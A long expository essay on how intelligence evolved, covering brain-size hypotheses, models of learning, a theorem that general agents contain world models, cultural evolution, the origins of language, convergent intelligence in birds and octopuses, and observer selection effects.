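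Experiments give mixed evidence on how far selection for better learning comes at the expense of other traits. Researchers bred a parasitoid wasp for fast learning and got clearly faster learners within ten generations. Their brains were no bigger than those of other wasps, and *What are the costs of learning?* reports only modest trade-offs in their other traits. Guppies bred for large brains did better on cognitive tests than guppies bred for small ones, but *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that larger brains improved survival under predation only in females.

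In one field study, flexible animals did worse. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, taught 154 pheasant chicks which places or colours marked a hidden mealworm, then reversed the rule. They released the birds at ten weeks old, and those that had been slow to adjust to the reversed rule were more likely to be alive at four months. The researchers scored each bird by how much it improved between its first and last 15 choices, so a bird that chose well from the start would have counted as slow. The pheasants also had feeders near their release pen, which may have made exploring less useful than it would be for a truly wild bird. Even so, the result shows that we can't assume flexibility raises fitness.

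### Climate, food and rivals

Researchers have proposed several pressures that could have made the benefits of flexibility outweigh its drawbacks in large-brained animals, mainly changeable climates, food that is hard to obtain and interactions with other members of the species.

The climate hypothesis fits the two-state model well, since a variable climate lowers *p* for any fixed way of life. But as the archaeologist Matt Grove noted in 2017, theory predicts that changeable environments favour animals that grow up and breed fast, whereas human ancestors became larger and slower to breed, and their brains tripled in size, as their environment became more varied. Grove uses Godfrey-Smith's thesis to explain how this could happen. Learning and culture can adjust behaviour within a lifetime, so a slow breeder does not have to wait for genetic change. However, many other mammals lived through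 the same swings in climate without evolving brains like ours, so a changeable climate can't be enough by itself.

Finding food can also be hard enough for selection to favour a large brain. *A model for brain life history evolution* describes simulated individuals who get food alone or with only their mother. The model produced adult brains and bodies on the scale of ancient humans, without social competition or accumulated culture. For this to happen, getting food had to depend steeply on skill, the environment had to be difficult, and the brain had to use a lot of energy to maintain skills. The model shows that foraging could have been sufficient, but not whether our ancestors' food really met those conditions. More skill is not always better in foraging. Higginson, Fawcett and Houston (2015), in *Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation*, stress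 that selection favours the best balance between the benefits and drawbacks of a complex rule.

The social brain hypothesis holds that the hardest problems animals face come from other members of their own group. The psychologist Robin Dunbar, who is closely associated with the hypothesis, reviewed Godfrey-Smith's book in *Minds, for the use of* (Times Higher Education, 1996). He complained that it paid far too little attention to the social world, which he considered infinitely more complex than the rest of the environment. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* explains that, under the hypothesis, animals solve an ecological problem, such as danger from predators, by living in close-knit groups, and they need large brains to keep those groups together. In primates, group size correlates with many measures of brain size.

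MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested what animals can do instead of measuring their brains. They gave a social and a nonsocial task to 96 lemurs from six species that live in groups of different sizes. Species with larger groups did better on the social task, but group size did not predict performance on the nonsocial one. This supports the hypothesis for social skills. But the study compares group size across species, so it has only six data points for that comparison, not 96.

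Basava and colleagues found evidence against the hypothesis in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. They compared the brains of all 79 species with good measurements, allowing for body size and how closely the species were related. Species that live on or near the seafloor, where there is generally more food and more variety than in open water, had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger, with a 95 per cent range of 0.08 to 1.07. Species that live in groups had brains 0.26 standard deviations smaller than solitary ones, but the range of −0.60 to 0.17 includes no difference.

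Octopuses are mostly solitary and have large brains, so they alone might have produced the second result. But the estimate hardly changed when the researchers repeated the comparison with only the 54 species of squid, bobtail squid and cuttlefish. The study's measure of sociality is crude because it sorts species only into solitary and gregarious. Squid in a school may also bargain and deceive much less than monkeys in a troop. The study is good evidence that large brains can evolve without a rich social life, but it can't show that social life had no effect on primates.

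Other comparisons conflict too. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) found a role for both pressures. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* reports no support for the social hypothesis in African mole-rats, some of which live in large colonies. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton and colleagues, 2018) avoids differences between species by comparing individual Australian magpies, and reports that those in larger groups do better on cognitive tests. Basava and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis that found a positive link between sociality and cognition overall, although most of its studies covered primates, other mammals and birds.

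The social and ecological hypotheses are less opposed than they appear in the debate, since an animal's rivals and partners are part of its environment. Bedau's *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments* (1996) criticised Godfrey-Smith's model of flexibility for assuming that each organism faces a fixed environment alone. When organisms adapt to one another, each changes the problems the others face, so some researchers see arms races as a source of endless challenges.

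### Why one general ability rather than many special ones

Each of these pressures could produce a set of separate skills, such as one for remembering fruit trees and another for recognising allies. The lemur results are consistent with this, since larger groups were associated with better performance on the social task only. In the two-state model, an animal gains nothing from being able to solve problems it never meets. Selection would favour a general ability only if it handled the problems the animal does meet better, or with fewer resources, than a collection of special skills would.

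Selection can favour flexible behaviour when an animal faces too many problems to have a built-in response for each. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, modelled an animal whose memory has a limited number of slots. Each slot holds either a built-in response to one challenge, which is always right, or a response that the animal learns and later forgets. They asked when an animal with only built-in responses would do better to give one up and use the slot for learning.

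Suppose the animal has 20 slots and faces 150 different challenges. A built-in response scores 10, a learned one 5.5 and a guess 1. If the animal gives up one built-in response, it loses 9 whenever that challenge comes up. It can then use the slot to remember the last unfamiliar challenge it met, and it gains 4.5 if the same one comes up next. If challenges come in groups of ten, and each group lasts about 12 encounters, this happens about 9 per cent of the time. Added up over the 131 challenges that now have no built-in response, the gain is about 54, compared with a loss of 9, so learning is much the better use of the slot.

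Selection acts against learning if the same 150 challenges come in random order, because the animal rarely meets the same one twice in a row, so the gain from learning falls to 3.9. It also acts against learning if there are only 25 challenges, even when they come in groups, because the animal already has a built-in response to most of them. In this model, selection favours learning in a world that is varied over a lifetime but fairly predictable from one moment to the next.

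This explains why a single learning mechanism might replace many fixed responses. But the learning is simple association, which many animals can do and which is far from abstract reasoning. In much of the range that Dridi and Lehmann examined, the best animal kept some built-in responses alongside the learned ones.

### What a general agent has to know

A mathematical result about AI agents clarifies what a more general ability would involve. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that receive a goal and act to reach it. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as getting to the river and then to a certain tree, or a choice between sequences. The number of steps in a goal is its depth. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

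They proved that such an agent's choices contain a model of its world, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result in each situation. Anyone who can see what the agent would do given different goals can work out these probabilities without looking inside it.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose shaking a branch brings down a nut three times in ten, and the agent has to shake it ten times. Before it starts, it must commit to getting either at most two nuts or at least three. An agent that always picks the likelier option will choose at least three. If the options are at most three and at least four, it will choose at most three. These two choices alone show that the chance of a nut is between about 26 and 35 per cent.

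Deeper goals allow more precise estimates. For example, if a result has even odds and an agent always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the estimate of the result's probability is off by at most 0.25 when the agent can handle goals of depth 10, and by at most 0.024 at depth 1,000. Richens and colleagues also tested this on agents trained in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The estimates improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

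By contrast, they proved that an agent whose goals always lie one step ahead can perform perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Whether an agent needs a world model therefore depends on how far ahead its goals lie, and a simple reflex may be enough for an immediate goal. Their sense of "model" is also more demanding than Friston's, since it excludes a thermostat's metal strip, which does not predict the results of different actions.

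The original proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world, which no animal can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of that state. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a model of the world.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how abilities such as planning and imagination arose in nature. An animal that had to solve simple either-or tasks at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a world model, which could then support many other abilities. They think this could make special explanations based on social life or uncertain food supplies unnecessary.

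That goes further than the theorem, which shows that a broadly competent agent must have a world model but not why selection would make an animal broadly competent. The social and ecological hypotheses are meant to explain that. The proof also assumes that every state of the world can be reached from every other, so it doesn't strictly apply to a world in which the agent can die. And it shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

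Survival may not require competence across many goals. A tick waits on a grass stem, grabs a passing mammal and looks for a place to bite. It takes these steps in the right order, but they all serve one way of life, and the ability to reach goals it never needs to reach wouldn't affect how many descendants it leaves.

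## How humans came to reason and speak beyond the needs of survival

Unlike ticks, humans seem to have many abilities that they don't need to survive. Children from hunter-gatherer families can learn algebra at school, although nobody used algebra for nearly all of our species' history. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it could not explain abilities like this. Later theories of human intelligence still have to explain how they arose.

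### Wallace's puzzle

Wallace's *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) starts from a principle Darwin also accepted, that selection improves an organ only as far as the improvement helps its owner. On this principle, an organ much better than its owner needs must have some other cause.

Wallace argued that the human brain was larger than survival required. He treated brain size as perhaps the most important measure of intellect, and put the average at 10 units for great apes, 26 for "savages" and 32 for civilised people. Yet he claimed that the people he called savages lived by skills hardly beyond those of animals, since wolves also hunt in packs and foxes also store food. He thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them. He could see how justice and kindness might have evolved, because a tribe whose members helped one another would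 be stronger. But he thought early humans could have had no use for ideas of infinity, or for the sense of number and shape behind arithmetic and geometry.

Wallace concluded that "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man in a definite direction", much as breeders guided the development of the dray horse. Darwin had read an earlier version of the argument the year before. In the letter *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869*, Darwin wrote "I differ grievously from you" and added that he saw no need for an additional cause.

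Darwin later gave his reasons in *The Descent of Man*. Even the people Wallace thought simplest made weapons, traps and canoes, and used fire to make tough or poisonous roots edible. Darwin attributed these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason. He also quoted the American philosopher Chauncey Wright, who had suggested in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870) that even a little skill with language might take more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else.

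Wallace's description of foragers was insulting and wrong. He believed, for example, that their languages had no words for abstract ideas. But correcting him doesn't fully solve the puzzle, because people can learn formal geometry, which hunting doesn't require. Mathematical ability is most likely a by-product, a trait that selection did not favour for itself but that came with one it did favour. Fingers evolved for gripping and making things, but they can also play the piano. Wallace's principle limits what selection can favour, but not what else the resulting organ can do. Still, calling mathematical ability a by-product doesn't explain it unless we also know which abilities selection favoured and how they extend to mathematics.

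### Reasoning as a way to get food

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) tries to explain both abilities. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another living thing that defends itself with speed, armour or poison. Normally the eater and the eaten both evolve over many generations. But an animal that understands cause and effect can invent a new trap within its own lifetime, long before its prey can evolve a defence. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of life the cognitive niche. Unlike most niches, it doesn't depend on a particular climate or food, because understanding cause and effect is useful in every habitat.

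Pinker's best example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who described how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They fan smoke into it, seal any other exits where smoke comes out, and listen at the ground for movement to learn where to dig. On one hunt, several holes missed the burrow. One man then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. He pulled the vine out and laid it along the ground to mark the line of the burrow, and they found the armadillo at the first attempt. This comes fairly close to the geometry that Wallace thought useless to people like the Yanomamö.

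In Pinker's account, reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Someone who teaches fishing, unlike someone who gives away a fish, keeps what they shared. Language lets people share knowledge with very little effort, which gives unrelated people a reason to do each other favours. Cooperation makes talking worthwhile, since nobody gains from informing an enemy. Hunter-gatherers' skills also take a long time to learn. Pinker cites data showing that the men bring in fewer calories than they eat until they are 18, and bring in the most at 32.

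Pinker suggests that our ancestors entered this niche because they already had free, grasping hands, ate some meat and lived in groups. He admits that nobody can test this statistically, since only one species has the full set of human traits.

Pinker explains abstract thought through metaphor. In English, a messenger can go from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance can go to a nephew, and a meeting can go from three o'clock to four. He takes this as a sign that people use their understanding of space to think about ownership and time. This works because the same logic applies. A parcel moved from one house to another is no longer at the first, and if Michael gives Lisa a farm, he no longer owns it. People can likewise use physical force as a model for causes of any kind. Because they can also combine ideas in new ways, as they combine words, they can build very abstract thoughts from a modest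 number of concrete ones.

Some evidence for this comes from mistakes that children can't have copied from adults, such as asking to do some reading "behind the dinner". Experiments also show that simple spatial tasks interfere with adults' thinking about time. These findings show that people connect thinking about space with thinking about time, but not which ability evolved first. The theory explains why science is so hard to learn. According to Pinker, people in most times and places have had exact ideas only of "one", "two" and "many", and have only been able to estimate larger numbers.

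Pinker also proposes testing his theory by checking whether genes that particularly affect intelligence, language or social life show signs of past selection. One of his examples is *FOXP2*. The human version differs in two places from the version in great apes, and a faulty copy causes problems with speech and grammar. Geneticists reported signs of recent selection on it in 2002, but a 2018 study of more varied populations found none. Even clear signs of selection would fit other theories too, because a species that lived mainly by learning from others would also need a brain adapted to do so.

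### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

Pinker's critics think he overrates what individuals can work out for themselves. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat without learning from others.

Their best-known case is the expedition of Sir John Franklin, who set out in 1845 to find a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped his ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew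 survived.

Franklin's last expedition is weaker evidence than it looks. The historian Janice Cavell notes that no detailed records of it have been found, so there is no direct evidence of what his men tried. Boyd and colleagues say the local Inuit lived in small groups in a habitat that was unproductive even for the Arctic. More than a hundred men arriving together would have needed far more food in one place than those groups did, however much they knew.

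The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. When explorers wintered there in 1853 and 1861, the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Without these tools, they could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and had no efficient way to catch the plentiful fish in their streams. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance passages that keep heat in.

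They remembered that these tools had existed but couldn't recreate them, and their numbers fell. One difficulty was that Inuit bows are hard to make. Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short bows with a backward curve and lashed a web of sinew to the back to stop them breaking. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and the population grew. Their new kayaks resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island, not the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests they copied the visitors' design instead of recovering their own.

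So for about 40 years, capable adults who knew their surroundings and knew the tools were possible failed to reinvent them. The group was small and shrinking, so it had few potential inventors, and wood may have been scarce. Even so, the case is hard to explain if people survive in the Arctic mainly through individual reasoning.

### Why copying is not enough

Copying does not necessarily help a species, even though it saves individuals from having to work things out again. Boyd and colleagues explain why. In a simple version of their argument, the right way to hunt is worth 10, and a learner loses 2 in time and errors working it out, so ends up with 8. An imitator avoids this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation. In one generation out of ten, conditions change and the old methods become worthless.

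While imitators are rare, they almost always copy learners, so they are right 90 per cent of the time. They earn 9 and spread. As they spread, more of them copy other imitators, whose information may be several generations out of date. Once imitators make up about 56 per cent of the population, they are right only 80 per cent of the time and earn 8, the same as the learners, so the population is no better off than it was without imitators.

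Copying raises the average only if it also improves the stock of knowledge. Boyd and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. People can work things out for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can make small changes to an inherited design, about half of which will be improvements if the design isn't yet the best possible. Or they can copy whoever is most successful, without knowing which of that person's habits explain the success. The result is cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations until it exceeds what any one person could invent.

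Luck can also contribute to invention. When Inuit hunters in West Greenland obtained guns, they couldn't use them from kayaks, because the boats veered off course before the hunters could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a partly submerged board to his kayak's stern to imitate a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him but made poor rudders, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards kept the kayaks steady, and over the next 50 years the boards developed into the modern keel.

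People also follow useful customs without knowing why they are useful. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, which protects them from toxins, but they give other reasons for the rule. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy even plainly unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. The children's habit is less efficient for opening the box but better for passing on techniques that nobody fully understands.

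*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether tools can improve without their makers understanding how they work. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by moving four weights along its spokes, and each generation of participants learned from the one before. According to the French research organisation CNRS, the wheel goes faster when the weights are closer to the axle, and accelerates more when its centre of mass is higher. The researchers tested participants' understanding with ten pairs of wheels, five for each effect.

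The wheels improved over the generations, but the participants' understanding did not. Letting people pass on their theories did not noticeably change how fast the wheels improved. Most of the theories covered only one of the two effects, and they narrowed the range of designs that the next participants tried.

The experiment shows that people can improve a technology without understanding it, but the task suits trial and error unusually well because the participants already had a wheel, a clear goal and only four weights to move. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports a repeat of the study in Gothenburg, compares it with two earlier versions, and concludes that social learning can't be separated from causal reasoning. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that copying without understanding works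 only while conditions stay the same. Someone who has to adapt a technique to new materials will often need to know why it worked. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* found signs in a basket-making experiment that causal reasoning matters for making and improving simple tools.

These objections narrow the gap between the two theories. Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and argue that weapons and reasoning about causes developed together, from stabbing spears to poisoned arrows. Reimer's keel fits this view, since he understood his problem well but found only part of the solution. Individual reasoning supplies some of the improvements, and copying preserves most of them after their inventors die.

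### Rivals in the same group

According to the social brain hypothesis, the main pressure towards greater intelligence may have come from other members of the group rather than from tools and food. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, explain how competition within the group could increase intelligence. An individual gains an advantage by being better at predicting others and harder for them to predict. Once everyone has improved, that advantage disappears, and individuals must improve further to regain it. Long relationships allow people to exchange favours, which makes cheating worthwhile, which in turn makes it worthwhile to detect cheats, and so on. A sequence of challenges that agents create for one another in this way is called an autocurriculum.

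Such an arms race would explain why selection might keep favouring intelligence after a species had mastered its food supply, which no fixed set of practical needs can explain. It could also explain why people habitually think about what others know and want. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues doubt that arms races produce new skills forever. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a few strategies that each beat one and lose to another, as in rock, paper, scissors.

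Another problem is that monkeys and apes also have rivals, but they do not do mathematics. Among the lemurs described earlier, those in larger groups had better social skills but were no better at other tasks. Competition within groups is a good explanation for social cunning, but it does not explain mathematics well unless cunning came with a more general ability. The theory is more plausible when combined with the others, because a clever rival who can also make tools and teach is a more useful ally.

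### Why language needed more than clever speakers

Language is some of the strongest evidence for human mental powers, and intelligence alone doesn't account for it. Many animals communicate, but human speakers combine words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, so that listeners can work out the meaning of a sentence they have never heard. With ten possible words at each position, there are 10<sup>20</sup> different 20-word sentences.

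For speech to evolve, speakers had to gain something by giving information away. Talking to relatives is easy to explain, because they share many of the speaker's genes. Talking to others can benefit the speaker if they return the favour. If a speaker loses *c* by giving advice, gains *b* from a similar favour in return, and has a chance *w* of getting one, then giving advice benefits the speaker on average when *wb* > *c*. If the speaker loses 1 by talking and would gain 50 from good advice in return, any chance above two per cent is enough. Sharing food is much harder to explain this way, because the giver loses the food.

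Speaking takes so little effort that lying is easy too. A stag's deep roar is a fairly reliable sign of his size, because a small stag can't easily produce one, but anyone can say "there are no lions here". Suppose a listener gains *G* by acting on a true report and loses *L* by acting on a false one. Listening is worthwhile on average only if the share of true reports is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If a false report does four times as much harm as a true one does good, more than 80 per cent must be true. Below that, people should stop listening, and then there is no point in speaking. Humans keep one another mostly honest by remembering who lied, gossiping about it and refusing to help liars. So language depended on some of the social abilities that Pinker's theory and the social brain hypothesis emphasise.

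Babies are not born knowing a language, so selection also had to produce the ability to learn one. Songbirds, parrots and some whales learn their sounds from others, but most monkeys and apes change their calls only a little with experience. Apes can learn many signs from human teachers, but show little evidence of grammar. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils, who shared no sign language, created one. Younger pupils then made its grammar more elaborate.

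Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is specific to language. Pinker thinks that selection shaped parts of the mind for grammar. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* lists language among the "cognitive gadgets", the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's term for ways of thinking that people acquire from their culture. The evidence from Nicaragua partly supports both views. The pupils there created a grammar that nobody taught them, so children must already have a strong capacity for language. But they needed a community, and several intakes of pupils, to develop that grammar.

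These requirements help explain why only one living lineage has full language, since other animals meet some of them but not all. Honeybees share interests with their hive mates, who are close relatives, but their dances communicate little more than where to find things the hive needs. Songbirds learn elaborate songs, but the notes don't have meanings that combine into a message. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but can't say where the leopard was yesterday. Our ancestors were probably unusual in combining cooperation among non-relatives, a talent for learning and a lot of practical knowledge worth talking about.

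Complex grammar would also have given its first speakers little benefit unless their listeners understood it. The first listeners may have been relatives and children, who would often share the speaker's genes or learn the speaker's habits. Neanderthals had the same two changes in *FOXP2* as we do, so they may have talked, although one gene isn't enough evidence to be sure. If they inherited the ability from an ancestor they shared with us, they would not count as a second origin of language. Pinker notes that unique traits such as the elephant's trunk aren't unusual in evolution, so language evolving only once doesn't require a special explanation.

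### What selection on individuals explains

Wallace was right that people without schools had brains capable of mathematics. This fact is better evidence for culture than for a guiding intelligence. If a forager's child can grow up to be a mathematician, that child's parents differed from Isaac Newton mostly in what they had a chance to learn. Newton learned geometry from Euclid and Descartes, and built his physics on Kepler's laws.

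Selection on individuals explains why humans learn well from others, because that ability would have helped children in every generation to find food and avoid poison. Richerson and Boyd (2020) argue in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* that dependence on culture also gave us a longer childhood. Selection on individuals explains science much less well. There's no reason to think that inventing algebra led people to have more children, and algebra is too recent for selection to have adapted brains to it. To explain algebra, we need the history of writing, trade and schools as well as the evolution of brains.

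Another lineage could evolve individuals as capable as humans and still lack most of what humans can do, if its groups were too small or too short-lived to build up knowledge. Cumulative culture is also hard to start, because skill at copying is of little use until others know something worth copying. Animals can make complicated things without culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich note in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without cultural learning, and that the main difference was how much faster human artefacts appeared.

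Even with the ability to learn from others, a species may take a very long time to develop science. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and the earliest written mathematics is only about 5,000 years old.

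## How often evolution has produced intelligence

Humans are the only living species that writes mathematics or speaks a full language. Some biologists think human-level intelligence evolving only once in almost four billion years is a sign that it was very unlikely. Others point out that crows, elephants and octopuses became clever along separate lines of descent, which suggests that evolution has some tendency to produce greater intelligence.

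### One species in 50 billion

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964) that humans exist because of a long chain of particular causes. A different chain would not have produced *Homo sapiens*, so he thought we shouldn't expect another planet to produce anything much like us.

In a debate with Sagan about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, Mayr supported this argument by counting the lineages that had become intelligent. For about two billion years, life consisted only of bacteria and similar simple cells, and none of their lineages became intelligent. Neither did any of the millions of species of plants and fungi. Of the 60 to 80 main groups of animals, only the one that includes vertebrates produced high intelligence, and among the vertebrates only one order of mammals did. Mayr estimated that as many as 50 billion species have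 existed, and only one of them founded a civilisation.

Mayr suggested two possible explanations for the rarity of high intelligence. One is that selection might not favour it at all, since millions of species get along without it. The other is that it might be extraordinarily hard to acquire. Brains need a lot of energy, and according to one theory he cited, our ancestors had to leave the trees completely before mothers' arms were free to carry babies whose brains were still growing.

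The figure of one in 50 billion overstates the evidence that human-level intelligence is improbable. Most species inherit their main features from their ancestors, so dividing by the number of species makes almost any trait look improbable. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which Mayr himself thought made them not at all improbable, yet 40 origins among 50 billion species is less than one per billion. It is more informative to compare the 40 origins of eyes with the one origin of human-level intelligence.

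Sagan replied that many routes might lead to a creature that can build radio telescopes, and that the chance of at least one succeeding matters more than the chance of ours. If there were 1,000 independent routes, each with one chance in 1,000, at least one would succeed about 63 per cent of the time. But nobody knows how many routes there are. Sagan also thought that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid, and he saw a trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Other things are seldom equal, because brains use so much energy. Gould's drunkard's walk also shows how the most complex forms can become more complex even if complexity brings no general advantage.

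### Repeated inventions

Conway Morris bases his optimism on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes that work like cameras, and bats and dolphins separately evolved the ability to find prey by echoes. He thinks the problems that living things face have few good solutions, so evolution keeps finding the same ones, including intelligence. His 2003 book is titled *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. The universe could be lonely even if he is right about convergence, because life itself might rarely begin.

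Lists of convergent traits are one-sided evidence because they leave out the cases where a trait could have evolved but didn't. Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand were isolated for tens of millions of years, and human-like intelligence did not evolve on any of them. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has used such cases to argue that human-like intelligence is not a convergent trait. Related lineages also converge more often than distant ones, partly because they start with the same genes.

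Lenski's *E. coli* experiment is a small-scale example of how much history can matter. One of its twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, but only after about 31,500 generations. The other eleven, kept in identical flasks, had not evolved it by then. When researchers restarted the successful population from frozen samples, it evolved the ability again only from samples taken after about generation 20,000. Earlier mutations had apparently made the ability reachable.

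### Apes, birds and octopuses

Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and strip twigs to fish for termites. In experiments, bonobos and orangutans have kept a tool overnight to use the next day. But apes are poor evidence that intelligence evolved repeatedly, since we inherited much of our brain from the ancestors we share with them.

Birds are better evidence because their ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later found that wild crows of her species also bend twigs into hooks, so Betty may have invented less than people first thought. Crows and their relatives also hide food and deceive one another to keep it from being stolen.

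The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot named Alex to name about 50 objects, as well as colours and shapes. He could count up to six and say whether two objects differed in colour, shape or material. Parrots have small brains, but their neurons are packed tightly. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut, yet its forebrain has more neurons than the forebrain of a macaque monkey, whose brain is about as big as a lemon.

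Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number, and can recognise themselves in a mirror. One review that Shulman and Bostrom cite compares their abilities to those of great apes.

The octopus is the most distant case. Its last common ancestor with us lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in their arms. They can open jars, and some carry halves of coconut shells across the seabed to hide in later. But because their lives are short and they don't raise their young, they have little chance to build up the kind of shared knowledge humans depend on.

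### Did birds and mammals evolve the same circuits?

Birds and mammals solve similar problems with brains that look very different. The mammalian neocortex, which handles much of perception and planning, is a sheet with six layers. The corresponding part of a bird's brain is mostly clusters of neurons. But both have similar circuits, in which some neurons receive signals from the senses, others process them, and others send out the results. Anatomists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited these circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately.

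Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 suggest that birds and mammals inherited some features of their brain circuits from a common ancestor and evolved others separately. Fernando García-Moreno's group in Spain traced where and when neurons form in the embryos of chickens, geckos and mice. Neurons that do similar jobs in the adult brain's sensory circuits formed in different places and at different times, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Henrik Kaessmann's group in Germany compared gene activity in individual brain cells. Inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, were similar in birds and mammals, but many excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged. Stein Aerts's group in Belgium found that some excitatory neurons in birds resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

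Evolution seems to have built elaborate circuits at least twice, partly from the same kinds of cell, so a clever animal doesn't need a layered cortex. But both groups began with the neurons of their common ancestor, so we can't conclude that either type of brain evolves easily from scratch.

### How far other animals are from language

The best evidence that an animal can understand sentences comes from a bonobo named Kanzi. Researchers gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have learned the right response beforehand. He carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. But Kanzi made his own messages by pointing to symbols, seldom more than two or three at a time, and he never progressed to long sentences as the girl soon did.

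Wild bonobos combine a few calls. Mélissa Berthet and her colleagues reported in 2025, from 700 recordings, that in some pairs one call changes the meaning of the other. Human language has this feature too, but bonobo pairs do not combine into longer messages the way phrases combine into sentences. Nobody has shown that dolphins have a complex language, although the 1996 issue of *The Planetary Report* that carried the debate between Mayr and Sagan described them as having evolved one. Dolphins do have individual whistles that work rather like names, and trained dolphins have followed short sequences of gestures in which the order matters.

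Mills and colleagues emphasise that tool use, problem-solving, communication and learned traditions exist in other animals, and they doubt that any single trait explains human technology. This makes a sudden leap to human abilities less plausible. Even if human abilities differ from those of other animals only in degree, the difference could still be hard to evolve. Apes, crows, elephants and octopuses have some of the ingredients, but none has a language in which it could explain how to make a hook to an animal that had never seen one.

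### What our own existence can tell us

The observer selection effect makes it hard to infer from the single case of humans how likely evolution is to produce human-like intelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however unlikely that was. Echolocation doesn't raise this problem, because we could easily have existed on a planet without bats and dolphins. Finding animals that echolocate is therefore evidence that the ability isn't extremely hard to evolve.

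How much we can conclude from our own existence depends on how we should reason about it, and philosophers disagree about the right rule. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main rules with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people do, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this setup, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

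Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as though you were picked at random from all the observers in some suitable group, such as everyone in the rooms. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails. So if you are in one of those ten rooms, heads is 100 times as likely as tails.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities in which there are more people. Before you look at the room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

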